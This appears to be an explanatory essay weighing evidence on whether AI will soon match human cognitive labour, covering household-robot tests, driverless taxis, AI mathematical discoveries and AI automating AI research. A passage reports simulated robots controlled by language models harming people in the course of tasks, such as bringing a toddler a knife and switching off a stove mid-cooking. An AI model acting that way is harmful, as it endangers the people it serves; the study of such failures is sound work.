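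*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, each rated by how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are bound to make it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. We therefore can't use the paradox to predict how long robots will lag, or to be sure that open-ended reasoning in law or science will be easy for machines.

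Physical Intelligence offers a more useful explanation, that robots lack data. The web is full of text, but nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and couldn't put it into words. If this is right, the lag could shrink quickly once companies have recorded enough of these movements. But a robot that learned to scrub from an enormous number of recordings would not have shown that it learns as quickly as a person, which is what Patel wants to see.

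### Coffee, a model car and dishes

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and work out how to make coffee. It must find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water, and press the right buttons. The test's strength is that the home is unfamiliar. However, it sets no time limit or maximum error rate, and one success in one kitchen could be luck.

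The model-car test, which comes from a forecasting question, requires a robot with suitable hands to follow instructions written for people and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. The robot must turn text and diagrams into a long series of precise movements. A single demonstration is enough to pass, so a company could train a robot on that specific kit.

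In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) set a similar task that is harder to rehearse. The robot must assemble a piece of IKEA furniture it hasn't trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. In February 2026 the closest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that positioned one type of plank while a person put in all the screws.

Barnett and Besiroglu's dish test is the most exact of these. A robot must wash dishes, take them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, in under 120% of the average human time. The evidence must cover at least ten dishes in a natural starting arrangement, and the robot's movements can't be pre-programmed. An error is anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish, and the error rate across full runs must be below 1%. Videos count only if they report how often the system fails.

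The time limit is stricter than most households need. Rivière and Denain note that a slow robot still saves its owner time if it works while the owner is out. A robot that took three times as long as a person but never broke a plate would fail the test, even though it would have shown nearly everything that matters about learning.

### What robots could do in 2026

Figure, a Californian company, came closest to the dish test in January 2026. Its humanoid robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes in cabinets, reloaded the machine and started it, taking four minutes and 61 separate actions without human intervention (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, since a company would need about 300 runs without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Rivière and Denain reviewed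 Figure's dishwasher work the following month. They judged the robot roughly 40% slower than a person and found no evidence that it worked in other kitchens.

In September, Figure sent its robots into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were new to their software, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* says that the robots recovered from mistakes without direct human help, but that the figures come from the company and have not been independently reviewed. The robots had also practised the same three chores elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, so the trial did not test whether they could do new kinds of work.

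Physical Intelligence tested its model on new kinds of work, using a list of chores that Holson had published as a challenge to roboticists. The chores included using a key and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid robot olympics*, washing grease off a pan in a sink. The company trained the model on under nine hours of data for most of the chores, and it succeeded 52% of the time on average. A comparison model without earlier robot training never succeeded. Nine hours is impressively little for a robot but far more than an adult needs to learn to use a new key, and Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person to turn one. To pass the coffee test reliably, a robot would have to cope with new homes and unfamiliar appliances at the same time.

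A robotics model's success rate may be lower in another laboratory than in its developer's own tests. *π0.5*, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, had an 83% success rate in one of the company's evaluations. *MolmoB0T* (2026) tested a version of it with a real robot arm on ten simple tasks, such as putting a spoon on a tray, and it succeeded in 27% of 30 attempts. The researchers' own model, trained in simulation, scored 90%. These results show how much success depends on the set-up, but they don't show that the 83% was wrong, because the tasks and robots differed from the company's and the researchers had an interest in the result.

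Simulated kitchens make independent testing easier. One such benchmark, RoboCasa365, has 365 tasks for a single arm on a mobile base (*Auriga Technical Report*, 2026). Its maintainers re-tested one recent system, and *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports their results.

| Task | Success in 30 attempts |
|---|---|
| Move an object from the sink to the counter | 97% |
| Open a drawer | 73% |
| Close the fridge | 53% |
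| Load the dishwasher | 23% |
| Put a mug in the coffee machine | 17% |
| Turn off the stove | 13% |
| Get toasted bread | 0% |

The benchmark supplies practice demonstrations for all these kinds of task, yet this system usually failed at a single step of making coffee. Other systems may do better.

Changing the home also makes a large difference in simulation. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's Gemma model directs a robot and the household's smart devices. Gemma passed 60.3% of tasks in the main test house, but only 42.0% of the same tasks in ten other homes. A scripted program had already completed every task in those homes, so the simulated robot was physically capable of the work. Gemma's mistakes included switching off the stove while a resident was cooking.

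The best evidence for a link between robotics and office work is that general-purpose models have started to beat specialised robotics models. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which GPT-6 Astra handled objects better than the leading models built for robots. We would expect this if both kinds of work drew on a common ability. But in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Astra succeeded in only 76 of 182 object-handling assignments, and Anthropic's Fable succeeded in 45. In another test from that paper, Astra had to make a humanoid robot sit down. It found the target in six episodes, and in five of them it came within 20 centimetres and tried to sit, but it never succeeded.

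Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that models with good judgement in text don't reliably show it when controlling a robot. They put five Claude models through everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but with the robot they often misinterpreted their surroundings. The small Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use. But the result shows that a model can fail by misinterpreting its surroundings, even in situations it handles well in writing.

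Customers' homes may soon provide better evidence than company trials. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is relying on humanoids to provide a cleaning service. Market Business News reports that another company, 1X, is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human supervisor for unfamiliar tasks. To judge such services, we would need to know how often a person intervenes, because a clean kitchen doesn't show whether a person or the AI controlled the robot.

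### The long road to driverless taxis

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a convincing demonstration into a widespread service. In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He put the chance at 60%, and made about a dozen similar bets because almost everyone he spoke to thought that was too high. He lost, as the first service that might have met his terms was in Phoenix in 2022 and no one was close to ten cities a year later.

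Christiano concluded that "pretty good" is much further from "actually good enough" than it looks from outside. The difference is clear in another of Barnett and Besiroglu's criteria, which required Tesla's self-driving cars to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. A car that made one every 1,000 miles would be 100 times worse than that, but it would still complete a 100-mile demonstration without a major mistake about 90% of the time.

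Looking back, he didn't think his bet had been foolish. He thought a 30–40% chance would have been reasonable, and 10% about as wrong as 60%. In 2023 he guessed that ten of the 50 largest US cities would have a driverless service in about two and a half years. Almost three years later, Waymo's website listed 11 such cities, though he thought at least a few still had waiting lists. Waymo had become an ordinary way to get around San Francisco. He now thinks driverless services have spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

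Driverless taxi services still depend on people. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, said in October 2025 that remote staff were more involved than passengers might expect. The companies also choose where their cars operate. A driverless taxi can therefore replace the driver on a particular trip without being able to drive everywhere a person can.

Christiano warns against assuming that reliability will hold back office work as much as it does driving. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, and drivers have to make snap decisions without checking them. A programmer can run tests and think again before anyone uses the code. Driving is a closer comparison for cognitive labour that people do in real time and can't easily undo, such as directing air traffic.

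### Why a pass would count for more than a failure

While driverless taxis spread from one city to 11, language models went from struggling with school mathematics to solving nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Anyone who used the taxis to gauge AI's progress at desk work would have badly underestimated it. A physical criterion can also produce a false positive. Waymo automated a skilled human job in parts of 11 cities, after more than 15 years of testing on public roads, but its cars can't do desk work such as accounting.

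A pass would be strong evidence only if the robot had learned the way Patel has in mind. Outsiders would have to choose the homes and chores after training ended, and nobody could take over by remote control. The robot could get no more instruction than a new cleaner does. Current models already have much of the book knowledge that office jobs require, so a robot that learned this quickly would suggest that AI could now learn the rest on the job.

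Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of passing such a test within two years if AI will soon match human cognitive labour, and a 5% chance if it won't. A pass would raise an estimate that AI will soon do so from 20% to 60%. A failure would lower it from 20% to only about 16%, because hardware, safety or a lack of recordings would probably hold robots back in either case. Marcus and Brundage left robotics out of their list of ten tasks, which makes sense for a claim about work done through a computer.

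## Original discovery

Some sceptics want a machine to make an original discovery before they accept that AI will soon match human cognitive labour, though few adults ever make one. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, for instance, include "Nobel-caliber" discoveries. These sceptics suspect that a system trained on human writing can only repeat or rearrange what people already know.

People use the word "discovery" for at least four achievements:

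- Searching a space that people have defined. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo found a strong move in the board game Go that experts hadn't expected, now known as "move 37".
- Solving a problem that people have posed, such as proving a conjecture.
- Posing a new problem that turns out to be fruitful. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems.
- Creating a new theory, as Einstein did when he explained gravity as the curvature of space and time.

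The mathematical discoveries that AI made in 2026 were searches or solutions. The two best-known tests of originality require more than that.

### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer, argued in 1843 that such a machine could not originate anything. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned her objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), because they thought Turing's game encouraged programmers to build machines that trick people. To pass, a machine has to produce something new, such as a novel, a piece of music or an idea, that its designers did not engineer it to produce and that isn't the result of a hardware fluke. The designers must also be unable to explain how their code led to the result, according to meghan elizabeth's summary in *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing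 Test At Detecting AI*.

The last condition made more sense in 2001, when a programmer could usually work out why a program had done something. Nobody can trace a language model's proof step by step through billions of learned numbers. If the test requires that kind of explanation, nearly everything a model writes would meet the condition, including routine emails, but almost nothing would if a general account such as "we rewarded it for correct proofs" is enough. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) adds that a surprising result isn't necessarily a creative one. The test also suits labour poorly, because a firm that buys payroll software wants it to do exactly what its designers intended.

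### Training a machine on the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more concrete test. Testers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, "as Einstein did in 1915". If it could, "that would be AGI", he says in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) wrongly dates Einstein's theory to 1950.

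Hassabis suggested a cutoff of 1900 in an earlier version of the test, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Timeline for AGI*. That would be much harder than a cutoff of 1911. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity, so a machine with the later cutoff would start with roughly what he knew then. Hassabis also said he would want several feats of this kind, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, and a check for weaknesses in other areas.

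Hassabis chose relativity because he wants an AI that can invent hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*). Zahavy (2026) gives a reason to expect failure in *LLMs can't jump*. He argues that generative AI is good at finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but has no mechanism for coming up with new explanations. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had few observations to work from, so he could not have reached the theory just by finding patterns in data.

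The test would first require a historical corpus free of later material. A scan of an 1890s textbook may include a modern preface or have the wrong date. Later editions of Einstein's early papers have footnotes explaining where the ideas led, and a single one could reveal the answer.

There might also be too little text to train on. Current models learn from a large part of the internet, and far less writing survives from before 1912. A model trained only on that older writing might fail because it had never learned to reason well, which would show little about what AI can do with more data. Testers could add text generated by a modern model, but that model's training data would include general relativity, so its choice of examples might contain hints.

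The testers could also give hints. Asking the machine to reconcile gravity with special relativity would tell it which problem to work on, and seeing that this problem mattered was part of Einstein's achievement. A fairer instruction would be to find the most serious problem in the physics of the day. The testers would also have to limit how many answers the machine could submit. With 10,000 theories, one might resemble general relativity by luck, and only people who already knew the right answer could pick it out.

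Testers would also need a rule for partial success, because Einstein took several attempts. In 1911 he calculated how far the Sun bends starlight and got half the correct value. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a theory with much of the final mathematics but the wrong equations. A machine that got as far as the 1913 theory would have done something extraordinary, but it would fail the test as Hassabis worded it. Testers could instead agree beforehand on a scale that gives some credit for treating gravity as geometry, more for finding the right equations, and full marks for using them to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since the nineteenth century.

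*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. Using several breakthroughs makes a lucky pass less likely. The machine could also request experiments, and people would tell it if one had not been possible at the time. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing a model on a recent discovery that shouldn't be in its training data yet. That would solve the shortage of text, but testers would have to wait for a big enough discovery and test the model before it was trained on the news.

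### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and he found that rescaling the grid can give slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

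OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced this proof in one go. The announcement doesn't say how many of the other problems the model failed to solve. Alon, Bloom and other outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version, with their comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The model had replaced the whole-number coordinates of Erdős's grid with a series of ever larger number systems. Number theorists already knew how to construct such systems, but using larger and larger ones on this problem was new.

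One of the checkers, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He says people had missed the answer because finding it required someone to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, try seriously to disprove it although Erdős believed it, persist in generalising the old grid, and know the right branch of number theory. The AI did all four, which Bloom attributes to "superhuman levels of patience" and a very wide technical knowledge. An employer could use both qualities, so the result is still relevant to labour if Bloom is right.

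Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at first mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He still called the result a milestone and would have recommended it to a top journal without hesitation. He estimated that an expert would have needed only a few short hints to find the construction, beginning with "look for a counterexample".

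### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether the speed of a flow that starts out smooth can become infinite in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. The proof describes a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

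People steered this search much more than the one in geometry. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It set groups of AI agents to work on all six that were still open, along with some easier ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used an AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

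Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the outside force in their version wasn't smooth. The rumour that prompted OpenAI was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models to solve the frictionless problem with an outside force. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)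 raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and the translation passed the check. But in October Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In September the physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had fully verified the 166-page paper by hand. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute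 requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. The result is probably right, but mathematicians have not finished checking it.

### Hundreds of papers in one release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had received about 4,000 problems, and a single agent working from a single prompt produced nearly all the results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Human steering is therefore a much less likely explanation than it was for Navier–Stokes. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems, but that isn't quite a success rate, because one group can cover several problems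 and some results make progress on a problem without solving it.

OpenAI translated many, but not all, of the proofs into Lean, so the release doesn't amount to hundreds of confirmed discoveries. One reported advance concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this advance would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged companies before the release to disclose their models, prompts and computing costs. Yet on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, without publishing it. The company kept all 1,147 pages private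 while five physicists examined them, so nobody else can judge the claim yet.

Claims of discovery outside mathematics would be harder to check, because a proof checker like Lean can't show, for example, what an enzyme does or who understood it first. Suppose a company announced that its model had helped discover a new enzyme, and biologists replied that they had studied the enzyme for years and shared their findings with the model. If the biologists were right, people would have chosen the subject and supplied at least some of the ideas. The model might still have helped, but the case would be poor evidence that it could make discoveries by itself.

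### Counting the failures

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that in AI mathematics "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 are an example. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many.

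The number of failures matters because even a weak system will solve some problems if it tries enough of them. A model with a 3% chance of solving each of 68 independent problems has an 87% chance of solving at least one. With a 0.1% chance on each of 4,000 such problems, it would have a 98% chance. An announcement that reports only the solution would look the same in either case.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a leading journal. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with no internet access, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had to write their proofs in Lean. Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the others solved none.

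The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every solution, including those from the original run.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
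| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling each time keeps the sums different but makes the largest number grow quickly. Erdős thought that no set could reduce the largest number by more than a constant factor, but Astra proved that some can. Astra also failed in another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, so the table does not show that it can solve most famous problems for a few hundred dollars. The total computing cost was over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved.

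The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the disproof relied on.

The score is also already out of date as a measure of the best AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, with many of the solutions in OpenAI's October release. The number of unsolved problems, which a sceptic could reasonably have cited, had fallen from 63 at the beginning of September to 51.

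### From open problems to office work

A 3% success rate is useful in mathematics because Lean can reject the other 97% at almost no cost. Where a person has to do the checking,

checking time per usable result = time per check ÷ success rate.

If a lawyer needs an hour to check a brief and 3% of an AI's briefs are good enough, she'll spend about 33 hours finding each good one. Even in mathematics, people still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the original problem. Lean also doesn't make a proof readable, and Buckmaster called the first AI proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

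AI could match human cognitive labour without making original discoveries, because most workers never make any. When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, he worked for the Swiss patent office, which paid him to examine patent applications. A machine that could do only that job would have matched the cognitive labour his employer was buying. Making discoveries also isn't clearly enough to show that AI will soon match human labour. Astra solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, but it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench's office workflows. Companies can also train models on mathematics by checking their work automatically, so AI was fairly likely to solve open problems whether or not it would soon be able to do most office jobs.

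The best reason to take these results seriously is that the models could not have simply recalled the answers. An open problem has no published solution to memorise, and Epoch AI reports that the training data of every model it tested ended before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems.

Not every claimed discovery passes that test. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results of August 2026 used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often recombine known ideas, which weakens the objection that AI does nothing more. Such recombination can also be valuable work, as when a patent lawyer wins a new case by combining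 known arguments.

Posing good problems would be more relevant to labour than solving them. A consultant may find that a client who asked for lower prices has a problem with late deliveries instead. Many managers and researchers do similar work, and they can't use a proof checker to find out whether they have asked the right question. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark doesn't test this ability, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover what to prove than to prove it. Gowers, however, guesses that AI will soon be very good at asking interesting questions and building theories too.

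## AI carrying out AI research

AI research is a small part of cognitive labour, but automating it could lead to the rest being automated sooner. The trends in benchmark scores and task length come from years when people did nearly all the work of improving AI. If AI systems take over that work and do it faster, an ability such as learning on the job might arrive in three years, even if past trends suggest ten. Researchers call this use of AI to improve AI recursive self-improvement.

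Some forecasters treat AI carrying out AI research as the most important leading indicator, because research would speed up inside a few laboratories well before office work changed. When Anthropic polled its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent said its Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this figure, if right, would be reason to "radically shorten" any estimate of the time left.

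### What the laboratories have measured

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure covers production code that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

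In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which grades its research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL4 work rose from under 1% of the total in February to 26% in August, and that no work had reached AL5.

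Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, a weakness that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges. If the models consistently overrate AI's role, the estimated level is too high, but the rise is probably still real. A human still supervises every task in the 26% of the work that AI leads, so the figure doesn't mean that AI has replaced 26% of the researchers.

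OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company relied on its own measurements, and the definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. In October its agents still succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People also set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

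OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July, but the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the company's data on real research tasks as flat. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, so small changes in either direction may not mean much.

### How good the research is

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster.

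Claude has also run a project with a less definite method, testing whether a weaker AI could reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers were scored on how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one they closed. Two people closed about 23% in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

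Anthropic tested judgement by collecting 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course, showing models the work up to that point, and asking what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, which favours the model because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

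Outsiders have found larger gaps. Kirgis and colleagues ran two case studies in 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents that can run experiments may still be unable to judge whether a finding is worth publishing.

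In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. Three weeks later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch studies AI but doesn't build it, so these results are only indirect evidence about work in an AI laboratory.

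Weak judgement may limit AI research less than these results suggest. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. If so, AI could speed up most of the work while people supplied the rare big ideas.

### Why most of the code isn't most of the work

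Suppose a research project takes 40 working days, 20 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes 20 days, so research goes at most twice as fast. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s),

where f is the share of time that the accelerated work used to take and s is how many times faster it becomes. If coding takes half the time and becomes four times faster, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

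If AI instantly writes 80% of the code and people need four days to write the rest, the project takes 24 days. Checking the AI's code adds four days if it takes a quarter as long as writing it would have. The project then takes 28 days instead of 40, a speed-up of about 1.4. Anthropic has already found that human review is a bottleneck.

Even this calculation assumes the code was worth writing. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

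Experiments are another limit, because they need chips and take time to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A team with enough chips for ten experiments a week can't run 80, even if Claude can write the code for 80. It can use AI to pick better experiments or make each one use less computing power, but it may not know which ones were worthwhile until they finish. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any earlier month since January 2025, though it also had much more computing power.

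Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it observed. A Redwood Research author thinks about fivefold would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of how fast researchers work, a true fourfold gain would make progress about 30% faster on Anthropic's estimate and 80% faster on the Redwood author's.

Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

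### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee it, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Their feedback loop has three links. Research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of the loop is

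algorithms' response to research effort × AI ability's response to algorithms × research effort's response to AI ability.

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If the product of these elasticities is above 1, acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first response at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, a response of 6.5 in the formula's units (4.5 ÷ ln 2). The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

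The estimate for the third response is rough because it has almost no direct evidence behind it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If researchers had become four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain would be about 9% per point, and the loop would have a strength of 0.56.

At that strength, a lasting 10% increase in research effort would eventually improve algorithms by 10%. The better AI would then add 5.6% to research effort, then another 3.2%, and so on. Because each addition is smaller than the last, the total increase in research effort would level off at about 23%, so AI would amplify progress without causing runaway growth.

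The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| The whole productivity gain came in the last eight index points | 1.13 |
| Human work is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold rate from another published estimate. The third row matters because they think AI's contribution to research has been growing, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise. Making people more productive doesn't supply more chips, so the last row corrects for this, using an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Since the fourfold gain is also probably too high, the loop is more likely to be below 1 than above it. But Cunningham and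 colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon, and the evidence is too poor to do so.

Even a feedback loop above 1 might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first half free would only halve the total cost. Some better algorithms also help only at very large scale, so progress could stall if computing power stopped growing.

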